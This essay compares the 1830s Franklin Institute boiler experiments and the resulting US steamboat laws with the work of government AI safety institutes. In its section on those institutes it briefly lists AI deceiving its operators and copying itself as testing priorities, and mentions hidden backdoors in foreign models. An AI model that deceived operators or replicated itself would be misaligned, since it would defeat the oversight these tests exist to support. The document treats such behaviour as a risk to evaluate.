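# Government-commissioned technical investigations that preceded safety regulation, and their lessons for AI safety institutes

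## What a commissioned technical investigation is, and what AI safety institutes do

In a commissioned technical investigation, technical experts study why a technology fails or harms people, and a government orders or pays for the work. In the 1830s the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why steam boilers burst. Governments later ordered comparable work on aircraft, cars, food preservatives and nuclear reactors. Since 2023 several governments have also set up bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All of this work raises the question of whether a public body can learn enough about a technology's failures to inform rules before a disaster forces governments to make them.

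The usual alternative is to wait for what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that moves an issue up the political agenda. Much safety law followed such an event. Legislators who act at that moment have the public's attention, but they know most about the accident that has just happened and may know little about the next. Experts who start earlier can consider a wider range of possible failures, but they have less evidence because the worst failures have not occurred yet, and opponents of a rule can point this out. An investigation that precedes regulation may still come after serious harm. Boilers had been killing passengers for years when the Franklin Institute began its experiments, which preceded federal regulation.

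### Investigation, inspection, criminal inquiry and regulation

Suppose a boiler explodes on a river steamer. A prosecutor asks whether the owner or the engineer on duty committed a crime, and must prove it in court. An inspector checks one boiler against an existing rule, such as a limit on working pressure. A regulator is the public body that can set such a limit and punish people who exceed it. Technical investigators try to find out why boilers of that kind burst, whether or not anybody broke a rule, and they may conclude that a boiler was dangerous even though it would have passed every inspection.

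Inspection therefore depends on earlier knowledge. An inspector has no standard to check a machine against until someone has worked out what makes it safe, and when a technology is new, usually nobody has. Technical work is kept separate from criminal inquiry because witnesses who fear prosecution have good reason to keep quiet. This is partly why accident boards, public bodies that investigate individual accidents to find their causes, leave legal blame to others.

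An agency can both investigate and regulate, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for cars. Its staff put crash test dummies in vehicles, run the vehicles into walls, analyze the measurements, share them with the public and set binding national standards. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke contrasts this arrangement with AI testing. Investigators without regulatory powers have to persuade others to act, because their reports aren't binding.

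Government funding can make an investigation independent of the company selling the product, and sometimes gives investigators access that private researchers lack. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives both reasons for government testing of AI. Companies were doing most of the testing of their most advanced systems, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which ministers believed only governments could contribute. But a government that pays for a study also chooses the question, and can often decide whether anyone else sees the findings.

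### Six steps from a finding to a rule

An investigation leads to a working rule only if a government commissions it, the investigators get access to the evidence and reach a sound finding, the finding is published, and legislators turn it into a law that is enforced.

Before a commissioned investigation can begin, someone in government has to decide that a failure deserves study, find the money and set the question. That question limits everything that follows. If a legislature pays engineers to test boiler iron, they will not report on whether crews are overworked, even if overwork bursts more boilers than weak iron does.

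The experts then need access to evidence such as wreckage, maintenance records, hospital data or the machine itself. How hard it is to get access depends on who owns the evidence. A well-funded laboratory could buy or build a steam boiler in 1830, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually sits on computers that its developer controls. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) warns that governments risk depending on the companies they are trying to regulate for the evidence they need to do so. Komaitis is arguing for many connected centers of expertise over a single global institution, but the warning applies to either design.

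A finding has to be right, and specific enough for rule makers to turn into a requirement, such as a plate thickness or a test that a product must pass. Plenty of honest research ends with a list of possible causes and no way to rank them. Experts can also reach a confident conclusion that later turns out to be wrong, and a legislature that moves quickly may write the error into law.

Publication lets legislators, rival experts and the companies concerned check the work. If officials base a rule on a secret report, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule fits the evidence. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable. For example, a detailed account of how an AI model helped testers plan a biological attack would also help an attacker. In 2023, the UK government committed to sharing its institute's results with other countries only where it could do so safely.

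Legislation turns the finding into a legal duty. A legislature can write the details itself or leave them to a regulator. It can also do nothing, or adopt only the recommendations that industry objects to least. Another possible outcome is a voluntary standard, which companies follow because customers, insurers or officials expect them to. Such a standard may change practice considerably, but companies can drop it without breaking the law.

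Enforcing the law then requires inspectors who know what to look for and penalties large enough to deter violations. Enforcement also produces records, which may be the first real evidence of whether the original finding was correct.

The six steps do not always happen in this order. Ministers sometimes act on a draft, and a legislature may vote on a report it has ignored for years because of a disaster. A law that follows a study is also not necessarily a result of it. Judging whether it is requires comparing what the experts recommended with what the law requires, and looking at what else happened in between. Still, the steps fit a boiler study of the 1830s and an AI test of 2026 well enough to compare how far each one got.

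### Kinds of evidence

How much investigators can conclude depends on the kind of evidence they collect. Five kinds matter here:

- In a laboratory experiment, researchers make the failure happen on purpose and change one condition at a time, which can show whether a suspected cause is able to produce it.
- In a case investigation, experts reconstruct one accident from wreckage, records and witnesses, which can show what most likely caused that accident, though not how common the cause is.
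- Researchers who compile injury statistics over thousands of accidents can show how often people come to harm, in what circumstances, and whether the numbers change after a new rule.
- In a risk calculation, analysts combine the probabilities of the separate failures that would have to occur, and so can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.
- In AI model testing, evaluators set a model tasks and record what it does, which can show that the model has a dangerous ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one.

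Case investigations and injury statistics require accidents, although a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can sometimes substitute for one. A government that wants to act before a disaster has to rely on experiments, risk calculations and AI tests, which do not require accidents, and accept that nobody has yet been able to check the results against an actual disaster.

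The results of AI tests also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task today may pass it next month with better prompts or tools. The UK government's initial plans for its institute included research on cases where evaluators underestimate what a system can do.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. The UK government launched the first in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to its own history, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery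 of Government changes*, 2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Ministers gave the institute the mission of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Much of the evaluation takes place before release, and people in the field call this pre-deployment evaluation. The testers' original priorities covered

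- abilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance in cyberattacks or in acquiring weapons;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias;
- how well a system's safeguards hold against people trying to break them;
- abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

The UK government hoped that this work would act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks. It also said that the institute "is not a regulator", does not designate any system as safe, and has no responsibility for release decisions. The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this voluntary arrangement proved in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British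 testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

The institute can advise, though. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, the day the institute published it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safeguards, and that the institute will publish details of proposed international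 standards for discussion. The institute's finding reached the prime minister and the public within days, but it has not yet become a legal duty for anyone.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it reached agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST planned to work with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as the US non-profit SSTI reported, made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google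 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

By early November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's remit. The center's staff run unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They help industry develop voluntary standards, and they assess foreign systems for weaknesses and hidden backdoors. They do not license models. They also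 represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that they consider burdensome, which conflicts slightly with their job of finding out what is dangerous about that technology.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reported on November 8, 2026. At that point it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had recently become an informal layer of management above it. But on November 24 the center asked for public comment on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The guidance is useful to other testers, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict a particular kind of model would also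 need test results.

Governments linked their institutes in an international network in 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They meet to compare ways of evaluating AI, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British institute, the American center and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, though this is weak evidence about what the testers do.

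Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, which will analyze the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Several cities were soon competing to host it. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) says the location matters far less than questions the government still had to settle by September: the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies, and what happens when its researchers uncover a serious risk.

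## Laboratory experiments: the Franklin Institute and steam boilers

On February 24, 1830, a boiler exploded on the steamboat Helen McGregor as it prepared to leave Memphis, Tennessee. Steam and flying debris killed about 60 people. In May the House of Representatives instructed the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on ways of preventing such accidents. Congress had taken up the subject once before, in 1824, after 13 people died in an explosion on the Aetna in New York harbor. Some members had wanted to ban high-pressure engines, but the session was nearly over and they knew very little about boilers, so Congress took no action.

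Ingham began by asking the people who ran steamboats about explosions. He hired one investigator for the Atlantic coast and another for the Mississippi Valley. According to *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, owners and officers refused to help and told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Customs officers who sent out questionnaires had little more success. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs surveyor who tried repeatedly to visit a steamboat in New York harbor in 1831 and always found the captain absent or indisposed.

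In Philadelphia, the Franklin Institute had independently appointed a committee of 17 that spring to study explosions. Its founders thought regulation was overdue, but that nobody would accept it until someone understood why boilers burst. They also thought the research should come from a body whose motives nobody could suspect. But the institute had just spent a lot of donated money on waterpower experiments and planned only to collect existing reports. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper in late August and offered to pay for more than that. Alexander Dallas Bache, a 24-year-old professor of natural philosophy and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, listed the experiments he wanted and priced them at about $1,500. Ingham told him to go ahead. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, follow the historian A. Hunter Dupree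 in treating this as the first US federal grant for scientific research.

The claim about motives was slightly overstated, since the committee included manufacturers of steam engines, fire engines and iron. But unlike Ingham's investigators, the institute did not need steamboat owners to cooperate.

### How a steamboat boiler worked

By the late 1830s a typical boiler on the western rivers was a horizontal iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A fire burned at one end, and the hot gases passed through two flues, iron tubes that ran through the cylinder. Water covered the flues, and steam collected above it. A large boat might have seven such boilers side by side, joined by pipes.

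The steam pushed a piston in the engine. In a low-pressure engine, cold water then condensed the steam, and the resulting vacuum provided much of the power. A high-pressure engine relied on the push of the steam alone, which made it lighter and simpler but put far more strain on the boiler. On each boiler, a weighted lever held a safety valve shut until the pressure inside was high enough to open it.

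Low water was dangerous because water kept the flues cool. Boiling carries heat away from submerged metal, which stays close to the temperature of the water. If the level falls, the exposed part of a flue has only steam around it, which takes up heat much more slowly, and the iron can become red hot. Red-hot iron is weak, so the flue may collapse under a pressure it would normally withstand.

Steamboat boilers ran short of water mainly when the boat stopped. On early steamboats the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the paddle wheels did, but the crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure. Passengers also tended to crowd to one side at a landing, which tilted the boat. Boatmen called this careening, and it made water run through the connecting pipes from the higher boilers into the lower ones. When the boat came upright, the water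 flowed back over flues that might by then be glowing. Langlois and colleagues note that most explosions happened at or near docks.

Riverboat engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions were associated, but they disagreed about why, and their explanations affected what they did in an emergency. An engineer who believed that pumping cold water into an overheated boiler would make it explode had a reason to leave the pump off.

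### The experiments

Bache did almost all the work on steam himself. Walter Johnson, a Philadelphia chemist, led a second group that tested boiler metals. The committee wanted to find out "what are certainly not causes" of explosions as well as what the causes were, because so many inventors were designing safety devices around untested theories.

Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, which let the experimenters watch the water boil. The other was made of iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Thermometers measured the temperature of the water and the steam. For destructive tests, the group used full-sized boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia.

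One popular theory held that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Witnesses had reported a blue flame just before some boilers burst, and a few people thought lightning might set off the gas. The institute found that water did not decompose in this way inside a boiler. Even if it had, the hydrogen could not have exploded without oxygen, which iron hot enough to break up water takes up.

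Another theory concerned unsaturated steam, which is hotter than it needs to be to remain steam at its pressure. A well-known steam engineer thought an overheated boiler held so much heat that any water added would instantly turn into steam and burst the boiler. When Bache's group injected water into hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the more it fell. The water drew heat from the steam as it evaporated, and the cooler steam pushed less hard on the walls.

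This result did not make it safe to pour water over red-hot metal. Steam is so thin that a boilerful holds little heat, whereas the iron holds a lot. In separate experiments, Johnson dropped heated pieces of iron into water and measured how much steam they produced. He found that nine pounds of red-hot iron made about one pound of steam, which agrees well with modern values for the heat capacity of iron and the heat needed to boil water. From this he calculated that the pressure in a typical boiler righting itself after careening would reach 906 pounds per square inch. Congress later limited steamboats to 110. Nobody had measured such a pressure in a working boiler, but Johnson's calculation gave a good reason to keep flues covered with water.

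Many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could make a boiler explode, and that a slow rise would at worst open a seam. To test this, the group in the quarry raised the steam in a boiler gradually until it burst, and the explosion was just as destructive. They also found that a boiler with plenty of water could burst. It was later explained that water under pressure can be far hotter than its normal boiling point. When the boiler cracks and the pressure drops, much of this water turns to steam at once, so a violent explosion does not need an exotic cause such as hydrogen. Mason's *Note on Boiler-Explosions* (1893) used this to explain how an ordinary rupture, after a gradual rise in pressure, could have an effect like dynamite.

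With the glass boiler, the experimenters could compare the water level they saw with the level indicated by gauge cocks, which were taps set at different heights on the boiler. Engineers judged the level by opening the taps in turn to see whether water or steam came out. But boiling water foams, and foam can come out of a tap well above the real surface. The institute reported that gauge cocks were inadequate, and in 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce put the error at up to six inches. Glass tubes that showed the water level directly became practical on steamboats only around 1850, when manufacturers developed a glass that steam did not cloud.

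Bache's most original finding concerned fusible alloys, mixtures of metals such as lead and tin that melt at a low temperature. French law required boilers to have plates of such an alloy covering small holes in the shell. If the boiler overheated, the plate was supposed to melt and let the steam out. Bache tested a series of alloys under steam pressure. In four trials of one alloy, the plate gave way at a higher temperature than the one at which the same metal became liquid outside the boiler.

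Bache worked out that the alloy in the plates did not melt all at once. The steam squeezed out the parts that melted first, and what remained was harder to melt and packed together, blocking the hole. A plate meant to open at a safe temperature might therefore stay shut well above it, and the thicker plates that France had recently ordered would not help. Bache proposed putting the alloy in a closed tube inside the boiler, where the heat could reach it but the pressure could not. A government had required the plates for years without anyone publishing the defect. It would have been very hard to find from wreckage, because an investigator would have seen only a plate that had failed to melt.

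Johnson's group built machines to stretch samples of cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper at high temperatures. According to Invention & Technology, nobody in America had done such research before. The institute also showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened boiler metal that had no water against it. Builders needed this information because they could not judge a plate's strength by looking at it. Senators later heard that one piece of boiler iron could be several times as strong as another of the same thickness and apparent quality.

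### From the reports to the 1838 act

The Franklin Institute published the 84-page first part of its report on explosions in 1836 and sent its report on materials to the House in 1837. The committee's general report also recommended a law that would create a system for inspecting and certifying boilers, set minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and crew qualifications, and penalize people who broke the rules.

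Congress showed little interest at first. Senator Daniel Webster recalled a colleague's view that the government should "attend to its own business" and let the people attend to theirs. But explosions continued, and President Martin Van Buren asked for legislation in his annual message of 1837. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not act on it.

On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded just after it had picked up a group of immigrants near Cincinnati. Fragments of the boat landed a quarter of a mile away, on the Kentucky side of the Ohio River. The Senate Committee on Commerce put the deaths at 120, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Invention & Technology reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which implies over 180 deaths. The disaster led the House to act, and the bill became law in July. The senators also listed explosions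 that year on the Oronoko and the Pulaski, which killed 130 and 138 people.

The 1838 act, the first federal safety regulation, required boiler inspections every six months. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income from the job was the $5 the boat owner paid them for each inspection. The act contained no criteria for judging a boiler. It did not require a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water at more than its working pressure to see whether it holds. Testing with water is much safer than testing with steam, because water hardly expands when a boiler gives way. Without such a test, an inspector could not tell how strong the iron was just by looking at it.

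Under the law Congress passed, crew members whose negligence caused a death were guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labor. In lawsuits against owners, the explosion counted as evidence that the owner or the crew had been negligent, unless they could show otherwise. Congress adopted the institute's proposals for inspection and penalties, but left out most of the minimum standards that inspectors would have used to decide what to look for, which were the part of the proposals that depended most on the experiments.

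Congress did include one technical rule that was probably a bad one, which required crews to open the safety valve when they stopped the boat. Bache had warned in 1831 that opening the valve could cause an explosion if the water was low, because the drop in pressure would make the remaining water foam up against the hot iron. The Senate Committee on Commerce made a similar objection in 1840 and wanted crews to keep pumping water while the valve was open.

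Enforcement was also poor. The same senators reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the captain's word that everything was in good condition, and that the law did not punish this. Skilled steamboat engineers complained that the act treated them as criminals while doing nothing to keep untrained men out of the engine room. The presumption of negligence formally applied only to lawsuits against owners, but its wording extended to employees, and the engineers thought it took away their right to be presumed innocent. Few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

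### Publication and the 1852 act

Hardly anyone on the rivers had read the institute's report. The print run was 500 copies, although the institute's journal also published the report in installments. Those who did see such work could find it hard to understand. In 1843 a group of engineers told Congress that scientific writers on explosions made the subject "most vague, unaccountable, and mysterious".

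In 1840, four years after Congress received the Franklin Institute's report, the Senate Committee on Commerce, which was responsible for amending the law, was still relying on one of the errors that the government had paid to correct. The committee's own report described how a careened boat could explode after coming upright. It said that water flows back over red-hot flues and makes a great deal of steam, which matched Johnson's experiments. But it added that foam rising into the overheated steam would also turn instantly to steam, a theory that Bache's group had disproved.

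At the end of 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, completed another report on boiler explosions for the Senate. It included long extracts from the institute's study, and the government issued 10,000 copies in 1849. Langlois and colleagues call that year "arguably a watershed" in popular understanding of steam and boilers. The number of copies is only weak evidence of this, since not every engineer wanted to read about his trade. The engineer of the steamboat Knoxville, which exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, had turned down a pamphlet on explosions that same day, saying he understood his business and had no use for such books. This story comes from Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a nearby boat, who was an enthusiast for a safety device the pamphlet advertised.

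Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, paid for inspections with public money, and gave inspectors wide powers to order changes. It also dropped the presumption of negligence. Its technical requirements had different origins:

| Requirement of the 1852 act | Connection with the institute's experiments |
|---|---|
| Yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times the working pressure | Weak. A Philadelphia city panel had proposed pressure tests before the institute began. |
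| Safety valves, one of them in a locked case | Weak. The same panel had proposed this, to stop crews tampering with the valve. |
| An adequate supply of water to the boilers | Moderate. Engineers already associated low water with explosions, and the experiments helped explain the danger. |
| Working pressure of no more than 110 pounds per square inch | Moderate. A sensible limit depends on the strength of the iron, which Johnson's group studied. |
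| Iron plate stamped according to its quality | Moderate. It addressed the differences between materials that Johnson's group was testing for. |
| Fusible alloy shielded from steam pressure | Strong. Bache discovered the problem and proposed the remedy. |
| Licenses for engineers and pilots | None from the laboratory, though the institute had recommended qualifications for crews. |

The hydrostatic test, which Langlois and colleagues credit in particular for the fall in explosions after 1852, therefore owed little to the laboratory. The experiments were still useful to legislators, because before 1830 proposals for a pressure test had competed with proposals based on hydrogen or electricity, and a member of Congress had no good way to choose between them. However, the only requirement that came directly from a new laboratory result, the one on fusible alloys, caused the most trouble.

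### The Evans safety guard

Cadwallader Evans was an inventor and engine builder whose father, Oliver Evans, had developed the high-pressure steam engine in America. In 1832 Cadwallader sent the institute's journal a sketch of an alarm in which a rod rested on fusible alloy in a closed cylinder. When the alloy melted, the rod sank and opened a valve. Evans used the cylinder so that he could reuse the melted metal. Bache had been trying to keep steam pressure off fusible alloy, and he saw that the cylinder would do this too. The committee praised the design in its report.

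Evans kept working on the guard for nearly 20 years. In his 1850 version, a cup of alloy sat on one of the flues, where the boiler would be hottest. The solid alloy held the lower end of a spindle, and a weight pulled on the spindle from outside. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted, the spindle turned, and the weight dropped and opened a valve. The engineer could then reset the weight, let the alloy harden, and continue the journey. The guard appealed to officials who did not trust crews, largely because it could work even if the crew had noticed nothing wrong.

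Bernhardt argues that from 1831 onward the whole program of experiments aimed to produce a device like this. He points out that Bache considered the ordinary safety valve defective and that nearly a fifth of the institute's final report dealt with fusible alloys. But the institute's members never stated this aim, and Bernhardt inferred it from the kinds of experiments they did. Most of the report dealt with other subjects, and the committee's recommendations covered inspection, crews and penalties, so it is safer to describe the guard as one result that Bache cared about a great deal.

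Evans had tried to sell his guards on the Pittsburgh waterfront since about 1840, with little success. The best model cost $75, and most buyers chose a $20 version that sounded an alarm but released no steam. Engineers called the guard a "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance". They also complained that the alloy oxidized each time it melted and that the residue could clog the mechanism. Evans said the rotating spindle had solved this.

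A trip by the steamboat West Wind up the Mississippi in 1842 shows why the two sides could not agree. The guard went off four or five times after the boat left St. Louis. The engineer reset it each time, then lost patience and fastened the lever down, and a flue collapsed. Supporters of the guard blamed the engineer, and the collapse suggests that at least one warning was real. But tired people will disable an alarm that stops their boat four or five times in one trip, and a bench test of melting points would not reveal this problem.

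The 1852 act required boats to use fusible alloy in a way that protected the metal from steam pressure. It did not name Evans, but he held the patents, so the requirement came close to giving him a monopoly. He had written in 1850 that he would never use the law to force anyone to buy his invention, but by 1854 he was asking the Treasury to enforce the rule. By 1855 the Treasury had put his guards on hundreds of steamboats.

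The engineers resented losing control of their machinery to the automatic guards, and they continued to say that the alloy was unreliable. The Treasury paid chemists to investigate the alloy's weaknesses and, after failing to get Evans's formula from him, tried to steal it. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer in federal court for interfering with a guard, as an example to others. Bernhardt suspects that many more engineers sabotaged theirs and that some local inspectors helped them, though he has only circumstantial evidence. The inspectors' help would not be surprising, because the government had recruited them from among experienced steamboat engineers. The open revolt of 1859 drove the guard out of use by the early 1860s.

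It is unclear how much of this was due to the engineers' pride and how much to the device. Bernhardt thinks that the guard "apparently did not work well", and the Treasury would hardly have commissioned so much research on the alloy if it had been reliable. Bache was right that steam pressure spoils a fusible plate, and he was right about the remedy. Congress then relied on his finding about the metal to require a guard on every boat, before anyone had shown that a guard would keep working for months on a muddy river when operated by people who disliked it. A rule that set a goal, such as a reliable warning before a flue overheats, would have allowed other designs. The act's water supply requirement was closer to this, and many owners were already buying separate pumps that kept boilers full at the dock.

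### Crews and owners

The institute agreed with the common view that negligent or incompetent engineers caused many explosions. The committee must have relied on letters and reports from people in the trade for this, since its test boilers had no ordinary crew. In 1830 the institute's journal printed one of many such stories, about a captain who jumped on the safety valve when another boat overtook him and swore that he would beat the other boat or blow up. Haldeman wrote that hardly one engineer in 20 could calculate the load on a safety valve.

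But the people telling these stories had their own interests. Skilled engineers blamed untrained men who worked for lower wages and were taking their jobs. They also blamed captains. In an 1843 petition, Cincinnati engineers said that some captains taught beginners to keep the water low and weigh down the valve to avoid wasting steam. Passengers and officials tended to blame all engineers alike. Nobody had counted how often a crew ran low on water without an accident, so nobody knew how much riskier a bad engineer was than a good one.

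The Treasury had paid Bache to study steam, so the experiments were no help with the owners' incentives either. The Senate Committee on Commerce pointed out that owners usually ran their boats through agents, who might think high dividends were the best proof of good management. It also noted that insurance reduced an owner's losses without making passengers any safer.

The experiments also could not settle what had happened in a particular explosion. In 1838 three scientists examined the case of a set of burst boilers and concluded that the pressure had risen gradually while there was plenty of water inside. Charles Hinman, a practical engineer, thought instead that the water had foamed and misled the engineer on duty into believing there was enough when there was not. Both explanations fit the institute's findings, since its members had burst a well-filled boiler by raising the steam pressure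 slowly and had also shown that gauge cocks could mislead. To choose between them, someone would have had to examine the wreck and question the survivors.

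## Statistics after the fact: whether research or law made boilers safer

The 1852 act took effect in January 1853. By August, an anonymous engineer who had campaigned for it was reporting in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. In 1857 the Treasury counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. But even if the true earlier figure was half as large, deaths would still have fallen by about 60%.

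These comparisons don't show whether deaths would have fallen anyway. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian of technology John G. Burke treats federal law as the remedy for a system that had failed. Americans had believed that government could help industry but should not restrain it, and that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. In Burke's account, explosions discredited these beliefs, and the public, scientists and engineers pushed Congress to pass increasingly enlightened regulation.

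Mashaw thinks Burke's evidence about what Americans believed is rather weak. Burke, too, told the story of the steamboat owners who said explosions were none of the government's business. Mashaw checked Treasury Secretary Ingham's letter to Congress and found complaints about uncooperative owners, but no mention of that claim. He also found almost no argument about federal power when Congress passed the acts of 1838 and 1852.

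Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, questioned the other half of Burke's account. They thought he had never checked whether unregulated steamboats were becoming more dangerous.

### Explosions per person-mile

Denault, one of the three, had compiled the data for a 1993 dissertation. He corrected newspaper and government lists of explosions using directories of lost steamboats, and updated other historians' estimates of how far passengers and crews traveled. Traffic grew about fortyfold, from 50 million person-miles (one person traveling one mile) in 1825 to 2 billion in 1852, so the number of explosions could rise even as each trip became safer.

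Averaging the yearly rates over longer periods gives the following picture:

| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 0.054 | 0.39 |
| 1831–1838 | 0.020 | 0.21 |
| 1839–1845 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1846–1852 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about 85% before the 1852 act took effect, which is a serious problem for Burke's account. Langlois and colleagues point out that the steamboat death rate was of the same order of magnitude as the death rate for American car travel during most of the 20th century, although the car figures are per vehicle-mile and the steamboat figures leave out fires and sinkings.

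The death rate is less favorable to the unregulated system. It stopped falling around 1840 and was slightly higher in the years just before the act. Bernhardt, summarizing Denault's dissertation, gives a likely reason: boats grew larger and more crowded, so each explosion could kill more people. Larger loads also lower the number of explosions per person-mile without making boilers any safer. If a boat carries twice as many people the same distance, that rate falls by half. The rates imply about 450 deaths from 1839 to 1845 and about 1,100 from 1846 to 1852, so people who felt around 1850 that the problem was getting worse had some reason to.

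### The regression

To separate the effect of the law from the earlier trend, Langlois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several factors at once. In symbols, their main model was

$$\ln E_t = a + b\,t + c \ln A_t + d \ln L_t + g R_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $E_t$ is explosions per million person-miles in year $t$, $A_t$ is the average age of the boats, and $L_t$ is the average number of people aboard, which stands for crowding. $R_t$ is 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 in earlier years, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the other terms do not explain. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient of $g$ means that the explosion rate after the act was $e^g$ times what it would otherwise have been.

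The estimate of $b$ was −0.176, a fall of about 16% a year with age and crowding held constant. The estimate of $g$ was −1.049. Since $e^{-1.049}$ is about 0.35, the estimated explosion rate after the act was 65% below the trend. The same calculation for deaths gives a reduction of 83%. Both reductions were statistically significant, as were those from a second type of model designed for counts of rare events.

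I would trust the size of the yearly trend less than the drop after 1852.

The crowding coefficient, 4.13, implies that 10% more people aboard was associated with nearly 50% more explosions, which is hard to believe. When the economists tried other dates for the break, the coefficient fell to between 0.7 and 2.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Boats became more crowded over the years, so the effect of crowding is hard to separate from the effect of time.

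Langlois and colleagues also tried a similar variable for the 1838 act, found that it was never significant, and did not print the results. But the average explosion rate roughly halved between 1831–1838 and 1839–1845, and the yearly count fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839. A downward trend line across both periods can absorb a drop like that, so the regression is weak evidence that the act did nothing. The enforcement record is better evidence. Mashaw reports that the government brought only 18 prosecutions under the act in its first decade and won nine convictions, and that six of those nine defendants had their penalties wholly or partly remitted.

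### The missing explosions of 1853

Langlois and colleagues also used the pattern from before the act to predict what would have happened without it. For 1853 they predicted 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.00218, or 77% lower. With about 2.3 billion person-miles of travel that year, that means 5 explosions instead of 22. Averaged over 1853 to 1860, the actual rate was about 63% below the predicted one. They predicted about 131 explosions in total over those eight years, and 47 happened.

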